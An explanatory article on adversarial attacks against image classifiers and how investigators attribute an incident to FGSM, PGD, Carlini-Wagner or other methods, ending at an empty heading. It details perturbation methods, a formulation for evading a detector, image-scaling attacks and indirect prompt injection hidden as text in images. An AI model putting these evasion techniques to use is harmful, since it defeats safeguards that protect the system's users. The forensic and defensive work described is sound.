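# Adversarial attack families on image classifiers and how to identify which one was used in an incident

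## Adversarial examples and the investigator's question

An adversarial example is an image altered to make a classifier get it wrong. A classifier is a program that sorts images into a fixed list of classes, such as kinds of animal, road signs or the faces of enrolled users. The alteration can be too slight for a person to see, even when comparing the two versions. The US standards institute NIST (2025) traces attacks of this general kind to 1988, and to work on spam filters in 2004. It credits the name to Christian Szegedy and colleagues, who showed in 2013 that deep image classifiers have the same weakness.

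Researchers have published many methods for making adversarial examples, and different methods leave different traces. So when a deployed classifier makes an error that looks deliberately caused, an investigator can try to work out from the image which attack was used. The clean image is the image before the attack altered it. The perturbation is the result of subtracting the clean image from the adversarial example, pixel by pixel.

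### From pixels to a label

A colour image is a list of numbers, three per pixel, for the brightness of red, green and blue. Ordinary files store each one as a whole number from 0 to 255, and one step on that scale is called a level. Most machine-learning software divides by 255 so that the values run from 0 to 1, which is why papers write a change of eight levels as 8/255. A 32-by-32-pixel image, the size used in the CIFAR-10 test collection, has 3,072 of these numbers.

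A neural network passes the numbers through a series of layers, each of which multiplies them by stored weights, adds the results and applies a simple nonlinear function. At the end comes one raw score for each class, the logit. A function called softmax then converts the logits z into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The label is the class with the highest probability. Softmax preserves order, so that class also has the highest logit. The margin is that logit minus the highest logit among the other classes, and any successful attack has to make it negative.

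To do that efficiently, the attacker needs to know which way to push each pixel. The attacker works this out from the loss, a single number that measures how far the network's output is from a chosen label. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to that label. It is close to 0 when the probability is close to 1, and about 4.6 when the probability is 1%. During training, software calculates how the loss changes with each weight and adjusts the weights to lower it. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and calculates how the loss changes with each pixel value. These rates of change make up the gradient, and a single backward pass through the network computes all of them. An untargeted attack, in which any wrong answer will do, changes the pixels to raise the loss for the correct label. A targeted attack changes them to lower the loss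 for a particular wrong label.

### Why many small changes add up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offers an explanation for why a change of only a few levels per pixel can matter. It needs only a linear score, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results. Suppose the image has n values, the weights have average magnitude m, and the attacker moves every value by a small amount ε in whichever direction worsens the score. The score then shifts by ε·m·n. This shift grows with n, even though no single value changes by more than ε.

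Random noise of the same strength shifts the score far less, because the effects of its individual changes mostly cancel. If the weights are of similar size, noise typically shifts the score by about ε·m·√n. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the coordinated change shifts the score nearly 400 times as much as noise of the same strength.

The experiments fit this account. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error. Moving each pixel by a quarter of the brightness range, in the direction of the gradient's sign, raised the error to 99%, though people can still read the digits. They also changed the label that GoogLeNet, a deep network for photographs, gave an image by shifting its pixels by one brightness level. Adding random noise to a deeper digit classifier's training images reduced its error on adversarial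 examples only from 89.4% to 86.2%, while training on adversarial examples reduced it to 17.9%.

Deep networks are not linear, and theorists are still working on why they are so vulnerable to small perturbations. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) is a recent attempt to explain this for one large class of networks. An investigator does not need to settle that question. Over a small enough region, almost any network's score is roughly linear in the input, with the gradient as the weights, and the common attacks exploit this.

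### Four pixels and three measures of size

The form of a perturbation depends on how "small" is defined. Suppose a classifier multiplies the four pixels of an image by the weights 4, −2, 1 and 0 and adds the results. The clean image scores +6, and a score below zero changes the label. What is the smallest change to the pixels that brings the score below zero?

Suppose first that no pixel may move by more than 1. The attacker lowers the score most by moving each pixel the full amount against the sign of its weight, so the first pixel goes down, the second up and the third down. The fourth has zero weight, so moving it doesn't change the score. The score falls by 4 + 2 + 1 = 7, to −1, and the label flips. Of the eight ways to move those three pixels up or down by 1, only this one flips the label. The next best leaves the score at +1.

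If the attacker wants the change to have the shortest length in the ordinary geometric sense, each pixel should move in proportion to its weight. The squares of the weights sum to 21, so changing the pixels by −6/21 times their weights, or about −1.14, +0.57, −0.29 and 0, brings the score exactly to zero. If the attacker instead wants to change as few pixels as possible, the first pixel is enough, because it has the largest weight and lowering it by 1.5 removes all 6 points. In both cases, a slightly larger change takes the score below zero.

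| What the attacker keeps small | Change to the four pixels | Score afterwards | L-infinity | L2 | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest single change | (−1, +1, −1, 0) | −1 | 1 | 1.73 | 3 |
| Euclidean length | (−1.14, +0.57, −0.29, 0) | 0 | 1.14 | 1.31 | 3 |
| Number of pixels changed | (−1.5, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |

The last three columns give the norms, which measure a perturbation's size. L-infinity is the largest single change, L2 is the Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), and L0 is the number of changed pixels. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) count a pixel in a colour image towards L0 if any of its three colours differs. They also warn that none of the three norms perfectly measures what people notice.

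All three changes attack the same image and classifier, but they look different. One has steps of equal size, one has graded steps, and one is a single large jump. An investigator who could see only the changes, and not the classifier's weights, would have a fair chance of guessing which norm the attacker had kept small. Much of attack identification applies this idea on a larger scale, but real perturbations go through rounding and file compression, and the clean image is often missing.

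The budget, usually written as epsilon, is the limit that an attacker sets in advance, such as the 1 in the first case. Budgets in different norms are hard to compare by eye. In L-infinity, a common research budget is 8/255, or eight levels. In L2, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023) report in *Can Adversarial Examples Be Parsed to Reveal Victim Model Information?* that one standard attack needed perturbations with an average length of about 0.33 on CIFAR-10 images. Spread evenly over an image's 3,072 values, a perturbation of that length changes each value by only about one and a half levels.

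### What the attacker had to work with

The four-pixel attacker knew the model's weights. An attack that uses a model's internals, usually by computing gradients, is a white-box attack. A black-box attack uses only the model's outputs for images the attacker submits, which may include a score for every class or just the final label. NIST reports that recent black-box methods typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries. It also recognises gray-box attacks, in which the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the weights.

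An attacker who cannot inspect the deployed model can train or download a similar one, run a white-box attack on it, and submit the result to the real system. The real system often fails too, which is called transfer. The model the attacker used to compute the perturbation is the source model, and the deployed model that made the error is the target model. Transfer is rarely complete, and it can be stronger in one direction than the other. Goodfellow and colleagues swapped adversarial examples between an ordinary digit classifier and one hardened by training on such examples. Those made on the ordinary model fooled the hardened one 19.6% of the time, while those made on the hardened model fooled the ordinary one 40.9% of the time.

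Traces of a white-box attack in an image suggest that the attacker had some model's weights, but they are not evidence that the attacker had the target's, so they don't justify announcing a leak. The term "victim model" is confusing because the literature uses it for both the target and the source model (the one whose weights the attacker used). Yao and colleagues use it for the source model.

### Five attacks

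Most research on digital attacks uses the first four methods below or close variants of them. The fifth is mainly a physical-world attack.

- The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes the gradient once and moves every pixel by the full budget along its sign.
- Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of this kind and, after each one, pulls the perturbation back inside the budget.
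- The Carlini-Wagner attack usually sets no budget and searches for the smallest perturbation, most often in L2, that still produces the wrong label.
- AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence, among them versions of PGD and a random search, Square Attack, that needs no gradients.
- An adversarial patch confines the change to one region and lets the pixels there take any value, so that an attacker can print it and stick it on an object.

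An attack family is a group of attacks that share a constraint and a way of searching. Researchers still test against FGSM, which dates from 2014, and AutoAttack, which dates from 2020. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026) uses FGSM, PGD, Carlini-Wagner and AutoAttack, with a budget of 8/255 for the attacks that take one. It notes that some perturbations look like noise while others have visible structure.

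Real attackers may not use any of these methods. NIST describes a study of 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing web pages had marked as uncertain. The researchers found 100 adversarial examples among them, which attackers had made by cropping, masking or blurring images, without optimisation. An investigator should therefore treat "none of the five" as a possible answer from the start.

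### What an investigator can ask

The question gained institutional backing in July 2020, when DARPA, the US military's research agency, called for techniques that automatically recover the "toolchains", the sets of tools and processes, behind falsified media and attacks on machine learning. DARPA's *Reverse Engineering of Deceptions (RED)* (2020) sought this knowledge because it "may aid in identifying an adversary". According to Route Fifty's *Reverse-engineering deception-based attacks* (2020), the first phase was to produce identification algorithms and the second a searchable database of toolchains. DARPA said existing detection and defence methods failed in practice, where analysts have neither direct access to the network nor large training sets.

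Academic work on this problem separates it from detection, which decides whether an image is adversarial. *Reverse Engineering of Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations* (Gong, Yao and colleagues, 2022) starts after that decision and tries to reconstruct the perturbation and infer what the attacker wanted. *Adversarial Attack Attribution* (Dotter, Xie and colleagues, 2021) came from MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government. It treats the problem as part of cyber attribution, the established practice of tracing computer intrusions to the groups behind them. Analysts in that field combine evidence about malware, infrastructure, intent and a group's working habits, and the type of adversarial attack would be one more indicator.

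"Which attack was it?" can mean at least five things, and evidence that settles one of them may say little about the next.

The broadest question is which constraint the attacker worked under: L-infinity, L2, a few pixels, or one region. This is usually the easiest to identify from a perturbation, for the reason the four pixels illustrate. Yao and colleagues provide indirect support. They trained networks to infer properties of the source model from one attack's perturbations, then tested them on perturbations from other attacks. The networks transferred best between attacks with the same norm, so FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack formed one cluster under L-infinity, while Carlini-Wagner grouped with the L2 versions of PGD and AutoAttack.

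Knowing the norm narrows the list of candidate algorithms but doesn't identify which one the attacker ran, since PGD and AutoAttack both come in L-infinity and L2 versions. The attack's settings include the budget, the size and number of steps, and the constants in a Carlini-Wagner search. A good copy of the perturbation gives a lower bound on the budget, because the attacker must have allowed at least that much change. Most other settings leave weaker traces, and Dotter and colleagues had mixed results in recovering them.

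The source model is even harder to identify, though not impossible. For CIFAR-10 attacks on one type of network, Yao and colleagues tried to infer three design traits, each with three possible values, so guessing would be right about 33% of the time for each trait. Their accuracy depended heavily on the attack and on the information they had.

| Attack | From the true perturbation | From an estimated perturbation | From the adversarial example alone |
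|---|---|---|---|
| PGD (L-infinity) | 95% | 83% | 67% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 97% | 64% | 35% |
| Square Attack (L-infinity) | 44% | 44% | 39% |

Without an estimate of the perturbation, a Carlini-Wagner image provided almost no information about its source. The figures cover only a closed list of small networks and attack types found in the training data, and accuracy dropped on unfamiliar types. The adversarial examples that transferred most easily between models were also the hardest to trace, and those are the ones an attacker without access to the target would want.

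The image, the model and the query log can often establish the constraint, can frequently narrow down the algorithm and some of its settings, and may occasionally support a cautious statement about the source model. They cannot identify the attacker, because anyone can download FGSM or PGD in a free software library, as the researchers cited here did. Route Fifty reports that DARPA hoped the tool would at least reveal something about its user, since a modified public tool suggests some skill and an entirely unknown one suggests a skilled adversary with substantial resources. But Dotter and colleagues themselves cite Clement Guitton and Elaine Korzak, who argued in 2013 that a cyberattack's sophistication is not necessarily a guide to who carried it out. A capable group may well choose a crude public method because it works and thousands of other people use it too.

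## Preserving the evidence and ruling out other causes

Many attacks change no pixel by more than eight levels, and forwarding or re-saving an image can change pixels by as much. An investigator who starts from such a copy may already have lost the perturbation. Preserving the evidence therefore comes first, followed by ruling out more ordinary causes of the error, and only then identifying the attack.

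### What to secure

The most important item to preserve is the file exactly as the system received it. The investigator should copy it byte for byte and record a cryptographic hash, such as SHA-256, which is a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the file changes.

The model receives an array of numbers rather than the image file itself. Software produces this array by decoding the file, usually shrinking and cropping the image, and rescaling the values. Many systems discard the array as soon as the model has produced its output. Rebuilding it requires the exact preprocessing code and the same library versions, because some libraries smooth an image before shrinking it and others don't, even when their resizing methods have the same name.

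| Evidence | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Original file and its hash | Measuring changes of one or two levels |
| Array passed to the model | Finding content that appears only after resizing |
| Model weights, preprocessing code, library versions | Reproducing the error and testing suspected attacks |
| Score for every class, not just the top label | Calculating the margin and checking the reproduction |
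| Verdicts of other components in the system | Locating the part that failed |
| Query, login and file-transfer logs | Finding earlier attempts, or theft of the model |
| Other images from the same source | Learning the camera's usual noise and compression, and looking for a clean image |

With the file, code, model and logged scores, the investigator can reproduce the error. If the new scores match the logged ones to several decimal places, no step between file and label is missing (different hardware can alter the last few digits). A larger gap usually means that someone has updated the model or that the pipeline has an undocumented resizing step. The investigator should find out which before going further.

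Investigators need to save logs quickly because many systems delete them on a schedule. The model's query log may hold little of the evidence. MITRE ATLAS (2026), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes an exercise by a red team, a group that attacks a system with permission to test it. The team entered the network with a valid account, copied the target model and its training data, and made adversarial examples offline. It contacted the production model only to check the finished examples and then to use them. In such a case, most of the evidence would be in login and file transfer records.

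### What copying does to a change of a few levels

A screenshot records the image as displayed, often resized and colour-adjusted. Saving the screenshot in a lossless format such as PNG preserves the displayed pixels but doesn't recover the original ones.

Resizing mixes neighbouring pixels. Suppose an attack moved every pixel up or down by two levels, and someone then halves the image's width and height by averaging each block of four pixels. If the directions within a block are unrelated, all four pixels move the same way in one-eighth of blocks, which keep the full two-level change. The average change is one level in half the blocks and zero in the remaining three-eighths. Across all blocks, the average size of the change falls from two levels to three-quarters of a level. The pixels also no longer all change by the same amount, which was the perturbation's most recognisable feature.

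JPEG compression damages the perturbation less evenly. It splits the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and represents each block as a mixture of 64 wave patterns, from coarse to fine. It then rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of a fixed step, with larger steps for the fine patterns, which people notice less. A noise-like perturbation of two levels changes the strength of a typical pattern by about two units. At quality 75 in the common libjpeg software, the steps for brightness run from about 5 to about 60. Most photographs have little strength in the fine patterns, so the two-unit changes there round to zero. In the coarse patterns, the perturbation sometimes pushes a value to the next multiple, which leaves a larger change than the attacker made. The result is a mixture of remnants of the perturbation and compression error. More of an eight-level perturbation survives,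 mostly in the coarser patterns.

In slides for a 2024 talk, Mathis Hammel showed a classifier that labelled his altered picture of a stop sign as a 50 speed-limit sign with 99.9% confidence. It labelled a smartphone photo of the same altered picture as a stop sign with 97.6% confidence. Some defences deliberately change images to get a similar effect. *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2025) recommends scaling and denoising images before classification to weaken perturbations.

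The original image may have been adversarial even if a re-saved copy gets the correct label. An attack is also possible if the copy is still misclassified, because some perturbations survive compression and attackers can design them to.

### What attackers have done in practice

Before testing for a gradient-based attack, it helps to know how common such attacks are outside laboratories. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argued that real attackers mostly use simple tactics. They first checked the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradient computations.

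Apruzzese and colleagues also conducted the phishing study described earlier, using data from a cybersecurity company's working detector. According to the slides for their 2023 conference talk, the detector was uncertain about roughly 9,000 pages from July 2022 alone, whereas NIST gives 4,600. The vast majority of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. The team examined a small subset of the rest by hand, and the website for *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* offers screenshots of 100 evasive pages, along with a SHA-256 hash.

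PromptRiskDB's *Attempted Evasion of ML Phishing Webpage Detection System*, a copy of the ATLAS entry on this case, lists how often each trick appeared in the phishing pages. The most common were a restyled company name (25), a blurred logo (23) and cropping (20), while masking appeared only 3 times. The eleven counts add up to 147, so some pages combined several tricks. The pages evaded the image-comparison component, but other parts of the company's system still identified them as phishing.

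This is good evidence that simple tricks are common, but weaker evidence that gradient attacks are rare, because the sample contained only pages on which the detector was unsure. A strong gradient attack can produce a confident wrong answer, and the sample would have excluded such a page. The slides' answer to whether real attackers compute gradients is "We cannot prove it (yet)."

One reason to expect the pattern to hold is that attacks based on knowledge of the field can take few queries. Apruzzese and colleagues also studied a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on that knowledge.

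Newer data support the same conclusion. Ji and colleagues collected 451,514 real phishing pages from July 2021 to July 2023 and analysed 6,000 detection failures by hand. Attackers had removed login forms to disrupt the detector's sequence of steps, imitated legitimate logos, or recoloured or deleted a logo. One page evaded detection by showing Facebook's name in capitals and a different font. The researchers created the study's white-box perturbations themselves to test the detectors.

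Face recognition has a similar record. NIST reports that in the second half of 2020, the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool it with masks, deepfakes, and photos or videos of other people. In a later case, US prosecutors said a man had used wigs to get fake driving licences past the service as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

MITRE ATLAS now grades each technique by the evidence for its use. Its *Updates* (2025) defined three grades: "Feasible" for research settings, "Demonstrated" for red-team exercises or realistic demonstrations, and "Realized" for use by a threat actor in a real incident. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes work, completed with the April 2026 updates, that helped add more than 20 case studies. Even so, the July 2026 data grade white-box, black-box and transfer attacks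 as only "Demonstrated". Manual modification is graded "Realized", and so is the parent entry, "Craft Adversarial Data", which could mislead someone who reads only that entry. Several of the image cases are red-team work, including a printed patch that fooled a commercial face-identification service.

Recent papers sometimes make the evidence look more independent than it is. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) states that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade network intrusion detection, but this claim comes from Apruzzese and colleagues. All these records also depend on someone noticing and reporting an attack. A successful but invisible perturbation looks like an ordinary model error, and most organisations would log it as one. An investigator should therefore initially consider a gradient attack unlikely,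 but be prepared to change that view on fairly modest physical evidence.

### Testing the other explanations

**Ordinary error.** Every classifier makes mistakes even when no one is attacking it. The investigator can run the model on clean images of the same kind, preferably from the same camera, and count the errors. If the model confuses the same two classes in 8% of them, an attack isn't needed to explain one more such error. The investigator can also look for similar images in the training data, since an unfamiliar subject is often enough to explain the error, as it was for most of the phishing pages.

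Another check is to shift, crop or slightly blur the image and classify it again. Many small perturbations stop working after such changes, while a systematic error usually persists. This is only a hint, because a borderline image can also change label after a slight crop. A wrong label that disappears after mild blurring is more suspicious if the classifier originally gave it high confidence.

To check whether ordinary blur or noise could have caused the error, the investigator can add the same kind and amount to other clean images and measure how often the model fails. If the clean version of the suspect image is available, a more specific test for noise is to keep the size of every change in the perturbation, flip the directions at random, and add the result back to the clean image. After 1,000 repetitions without an error, the investigator can say with 95% confidence that noise of this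 strength causes an error on this image less than about 0.3% of the time. The error must then depend on how the original changes were arranged, as one would expect of an optimised attack. Blur needs the first test because its changes follow the edges in the image, and flipping them at random destroys that structure.

**Mislabelling.** Sometimes the model classified the image correctly but the label it was checked against is wrong. Two people should label the image independently, without knowing the model's answer. A software update can also shift the list of class names, so the system prints the wrong name even when the model picks the right class. Testing a few images with known labels will reveal this quickly, because the fault affects whole classes rather than a single image.

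Manual tricks such as cropping, overlays and altered logos can be seen by looking for them, ideally by comparing the image with an unaltered reference. The investigator can undo the suspected trick, for instance by pasting the standard logo over the altered one, and run the model again. If it now gives the correct label, the trick explains the error. A small added pattern could also be a backdoor trigger, which works because someone tampered with the model's training.

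**Image-scaling attacks** exploit the resizing step. Suppose a system shrinks a 1,024-pixel-wide square image to 256 pixels with the simplest method, which keeps one pixel from each block of 16. An attacker who knows which pixels are kept can change them to form a different picture and leave the other 94% alone. A person viewing the full-size file sees the original with some faint speckle, but the model receives the different picture. The resized array that the model received is worth saving because displaying it as an image reveals the attack immediately. If the array is gone, the investigator can shrink the file with the system's own code, then again with a method that averages all the pixels, and compare the results.

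The label may be correct for the resized array. If so, the classifier worked as designed, the fault is in the resizing, and analyzing gradients would be a waste of time.

Text inside an image may act as a command, such as an order to report the image as safe, if the system classifies images with a multimodal model, which accepts both pictures and text and can follow written instructions. ATLAS calls this indirect prompt injection, grades it "Demonstrated", and notes that attackers may hide the text from the user. The investigator should raise the contrast and run text recognition on both the file and the array, since the text may be faint or may appear only after resizing. The investigator should then cover the text with matching background and classify the image again. Replacing the text with neutral words of the same size and colour gives a better comparison, because it separates the effect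 of the message from the effect of having any writing there. A conventional classifier with a fixed list of classes can't follow instructions, although writing may still confuse it as any other object might.

### What a detector can add

Detectors of adversarial inputs are another way to test for ordinary error. Some compare an image's internal representation in the network with those of stored examples. Others alter the image slightly and measure how much the output changes. *A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that needs only clean images for training and combines two scores.

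The first score checks whether the network's layers are consistent with one another. Small auxiliary networks are trained on clean images to reconstruct the outputs of earlier layers from the output of the last internal layer. The reconstruction errors are fairly even across layers for clean images, but several attacks produce much larger errors at one or two layers. For the second score, the software slightly transforms the image and checks whether the model's answer changes unusually strongly compared with its internal features.

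Yun and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the chance that a random adversarial image scores higher than a random clean one. An AUC of 50% is no better than guessing. On CIFAR-10, the combined detector reached 99.85% for FGSM, 99.99% for AutoAttack and 95.95% for Square Attack. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, it reached 97.60% for FGSM, 99.99% for PGD and 91.19% for Carlini-Wagner. An older detector that compares images with stored neighbours reached only 51% against PGD on CIFAR-10.

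In these tests the attacker knew the classifier but not the detector. An attacker who knows about the detector can try to fool it too, and Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten detection methods this way in 2017. If the detector's score varies smoothly with the pixels, the attacker can follow its gradient along with the gradient of the classifier's loss. If the score isn't smooth, a smooth approximation often suffices. NIST cites later work showing that detecting adversarial examples is as hard as building a classifier that resists them.

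Yun and colleagues put their own detector through an attack of this kind. With a budget ε of 8/255, the attacker looked for the perturbation δ that solves

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; -L(x+\delta,\, y) + \lambda\, D(x+\delta)$$

Here L is the classifier's loss for the correct label y, D is the detector's score, and λ is the weight the attacker gives to avoiding detection. In 99.8% of 1,000 successful PGD examples, the direction that best fooled the classifier worked against lowering the layer-consistency score. Even so, with the threshold set to flag 5% of clean images, the system withstood the attack on only 21% to 23% of the images it had originally classified correctly. Pairing the detector with a classifier trained on adversarial examples raised that to about 93%.

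The better figures may be the relevant ones for an investigator, because an attacker can't easily prepare for a detector chosen after the incident. A low detector score still doesn't rule out an attack, since the attacker may have anticipated that kind of detector.

False alarms are the more common problem. If one image in 10,000 is adversarial and a detector catches every one, a 5% false-alarm rate produces about 500 false alarms for each real attack. The 5% rate holds only for images like those used to set the threshold. Yun and colleagues found that the detector could flag too many clean images after a severe change in the type of image. Resetting the threshold on suitable clean images brought the rate back to between 4.5% and 5.4%. They also call for resetting the threshold this way after any change to the classifier or its preprocessing.

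An image under investigation is already unusual because the model misclassified it. The detector's second score also rises when the model is uncertain, so an ordinary error on a borderline image can look like an attack. The investigator should therefore compare the image with clean images that the same model misclassifies, as well as typical ones.

Even when this detector correctly flags an image as adversarial, it doesn't identify the attack. It is trained only on clean images and produces a single score for how far an input departs from them, so an FGSM image and an AutoAttack image can receive the same score. Identifying the attack requires a separate classifier, but such classifiers don't establish whether the image is adversarial in the first place. Dotter and colleagues assumed that an earlier step had done so and gave their classifier no "unknown" option. It would therefore have to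 label even a non-adversarial blurred photograph as FGSM, Carlini-Wagner or DeepFool, another attack that searches for small perturbations.

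## FGSM and PGD: steps along the sign of the gradient

FGSM takes one full step along the sign of the gradient, and PGD takes many smaller ones. The size of those steps sometimes shows in the finished image.

### One full step

Close to the clean image x, the loss L changes almost linearly. If g is the gradient at x and y is the correct label, a small perturbation δ gives

$$L(x+\delta,\, y) \approx L(x, y) + \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i$$

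The attacker wants the sum to be as large as possible, but no single change may exceed the budget ε. As in the four-pixel example, every value should therefore move by the full amount: +ε where the gradient is positive, −ε where it is negative. The result is FGSM, which Goodfellow and colleagues derived in this way:

$$\delta = \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g)$$

Moon, An and Song (2019), in *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization*, make the same argument geometrically. The permitted perturbations form a box, and a linear function on a box reaches its maximum at a corner, where every value is at its limit. Almost every value in an FGSM perturbation is therefore either −ε or +ε. Two neighbouring pixel values both change by eight levels, even though one may affect the model's output a thousand times more than the other.

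In a colour image the rule applies to red, green and blue separately, so a budget of eight levels changes a typical pixel by one of eight combinations, such as (+8, −8, +8). In a targeted attack, the attacker uses the loss for the label they want and subtracts the step instead of adding it. The changes are just as large, so their sizes don't reveal whether the attack was targeted.

A pixel value whose gradient is exactly zero stays the same instead of moving by plus or minus ε, because the sign of zero is zero. This happens where the model ignores part of the image, such as a border that the preprocessing crops away. It can also happen across the whole image if the model is so confident that the gradient becomes too small for the software to represent. Otherwise exact zeros are rare. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient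 Descent*, checked the gradients in some PGD runs and found every entry nonzero.

The other exception is clipping. A file can't store a level below 0 or above 255, so a value of 252 that should rise by 8 rises by only 3. On a pure white background, clipping removes all the upward changes and leaves only the downward ones. If the attack was FGSM, any value that changed, but by less than the budget, should now be exactly 0 or 255, which an investigator who has the clean image can check.

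Rounding can also change the pattern when the image is saved. Attack software usually works with fractions, and a budget of 0.03 on the 0-to-1 scale is 7.65 levels. Rounding to the nearest level turns every change into +8 or −8. But *DMS* (2024) notes that software may instead round up or drop the digits after the decimal point. Dropping them turns 100 + 7.65 into 107 and 100 − 7.65 into 92, so the saved changes are +7 and −8. The save alone is enough to explain this uneven pair. Even with a budget of exactly eight levels, floating-point error can leave a value slightly below a whole level, and dropping the digits then lowers it by one level.

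Carlini and Wagner found that rounding rarely affected the success of an FGSM attack when the budget was 10% of the brightness range.

### Many smaller steps

The linear approximation gets worse with distance. Eight levels from the clean image, the gradient may have changed sign for many pixels, and FGSM never looks again. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, dealt with this by repeating the step. Their basic iterative method works as follows:

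1. Start from the clean image.
2. Compute the gradient at the current image and move every value by one level along its sign.
3. Clip any value that is now more than ε from its clean level, or outside the range 0 to 255.
4. Go back to step 2 until the chosen number of steps is complete.

"Adversarial Examples in the Physical World" sets the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which gives 10 steps for a budget ε of 8 levels and 20 steps for a budget of 16. This rule of thumb allows enough steps to reach the edge of the budget without wasting computing time.

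Kurakin and colleagues compared the methods on 50,000 ImageNet photographs and a classifier called Inception v3. FGSM halved the classifier's accuracy even at the smallest budgets, but raising the budget made little difference until it reached 32 levels. The basic iterative method reduced accuracy more at every budget below 48 levels. They attribute this to FGSM adding noise to the whole image at the full strength the budget allows, while the basic iterative method finds finer changes.

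A targeted version of the attack aims for the class to which the model assigns the lowest probability. On ImageNet, an untargeted attack may only change the label from one breed of sled dog to another, whereas the targeted version can change it from a dog to an aeroplane. A label unrelated to the image is therefore weak evidence of a targeted attack.

PGD, in the form now standard, comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. It adds a random start to the basic iterative method. Before the first step, the software shifts each value by a random amount between −ε and +ε. It then repeats

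$$\delta_{t+1} = \Pi\big(\delta_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x+\delta_t,\, y))\big)$$

where α is the step size and Π is the projection, which replaces a perturbation that has left the permitted region with the nearest one inside it. Under L-infinity the region is a box, so projecting just means clipping each value to the range −ε to +ε. The software also keeps the image itself between black and white.

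The name "PGD" is used for attacks with and without a random start. *Torchattacks* (2020) lets the user turn off the random start, and Doldo and colleagues describe the simplest form of PGD as starting from zero perturbation. Identifying an attack as PGD therefore doesn't establish how it started, and the start has a large effect on the traces.

FGSM is deterministic, so rerunning it with the same model, image, label and budget gives the same perturbation, apart from tiny numerical differences. PGD with a random start can give a different perturbation each time. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses were close together, but the perturbations were about as far apart as random points in the box of allowed perturbations, and typically at right angles to one another. An investigator who reruns PGD and gets a different perturbation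 therefore has no evidence against PGD.

### What the step size leaves behind

The table shows how four pixel values change over ten iterations with a budget of 8 levels and steps of 2 levels, starting once from zero perturbation and once from a random one. For simplicity, the gradient has the same signs in both runs, and none of the pixels is close to black or white.

| Directions of the ten steps | Change from a zero start | Random starting point | Change from the random start | Change in the saved file |
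|---|---|---|---|---|
| All up | +8 | −5.1 | +8 | +8 |
| Seven up, then three down | +2 | −1.6 | +2 | +2 |
| Up and down alternately | 0 | +3.3 | +3.3 | +3 |
| Two up, then down and up alternately | +4 | +2.7 | +6.7 | +7 |

From a zero start, every change is an even number from −8 to 8, because the steps and the bound are both even. A histogram of the changes would have a gap at every odd level, which no natural process is likely to produce.

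The random start fills most of those gaps. The first two values in the table reached the bound at +8, which erased their starting points, and from there they could only move in steps of 2. The other two never reached the bound, so they kept the fractional part of their starting values and can round to any level. Even levels are therefore more common than odd ones. Since values that never reached the bound are about equally likely to round to odd or even, doubling the share of odd changes gives a rough estimate of the share of such values.

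With a zero start, the pixel changes can also suggest whether the number of steps was even or odd. Ten steps of 2 levels, each up or down, always add up to a multiple of 4, so a value reaches ±2 or ±6 only if the bound cancelled some of its steps, as in the second row. After seven steps, a value that never hit the bound ends at ±2 or ±6 instead. An excess of changes at 0 and ±4 therefore suggests an even number of steps.

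These patterns depend on the step dividing evenly into the budget. With steps of 3 levels and a budget of 8, values that never reach the bound end at multiples of 3, while those that reach the upper bound can step back down from 8 to 5, 2 and −1. An investigator who checks only for multiples of one number would miss this pattern.

Small steps hide the pattern altogether. In *Reverse engineering adversarial attacks with fingerprints from adversarial examples*, Nicholson and Emanuele (2023) ran PGD for 250 steps, each 2.5 times the budget divided by 250. For a budget of 8 levels, each step is 0.08 levels. The total distance is 20 levels, the same as ten steps of 2, but about a dozen possible positions round to each whole level. The saved changes can therefore take any whole-level value from −8 to 8, with no gaps from which to recover the step size.

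Goebel, Bunk and colleagues (2021), in *Attribution of Gradient Based Adversarial Attacks for Reverse Engineering of Deceptions*, tried to estimate the settings without the clean image. They trained neural networks on FGSM and PGD images with steps of 1 or 3 levels, and 8 or 16 steps for PGD. One network told 8 steps from 16 almost perfectly on settings it had trained on. The test for estimating the settings also included steps of 2 levels and runs of 12 steps. On that test, the networks extracted some information about PGD's step size, with a root mean square error of 0.54 levels at best, compared with about 0.82 for always answering 2. They were no better than a fixed guess at the number of steps, since their best error was 3.4 and always answering 12 would give about 3.3 if the test images were spread evenly over the settings.

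### How close PGD comes to looking like FGSM

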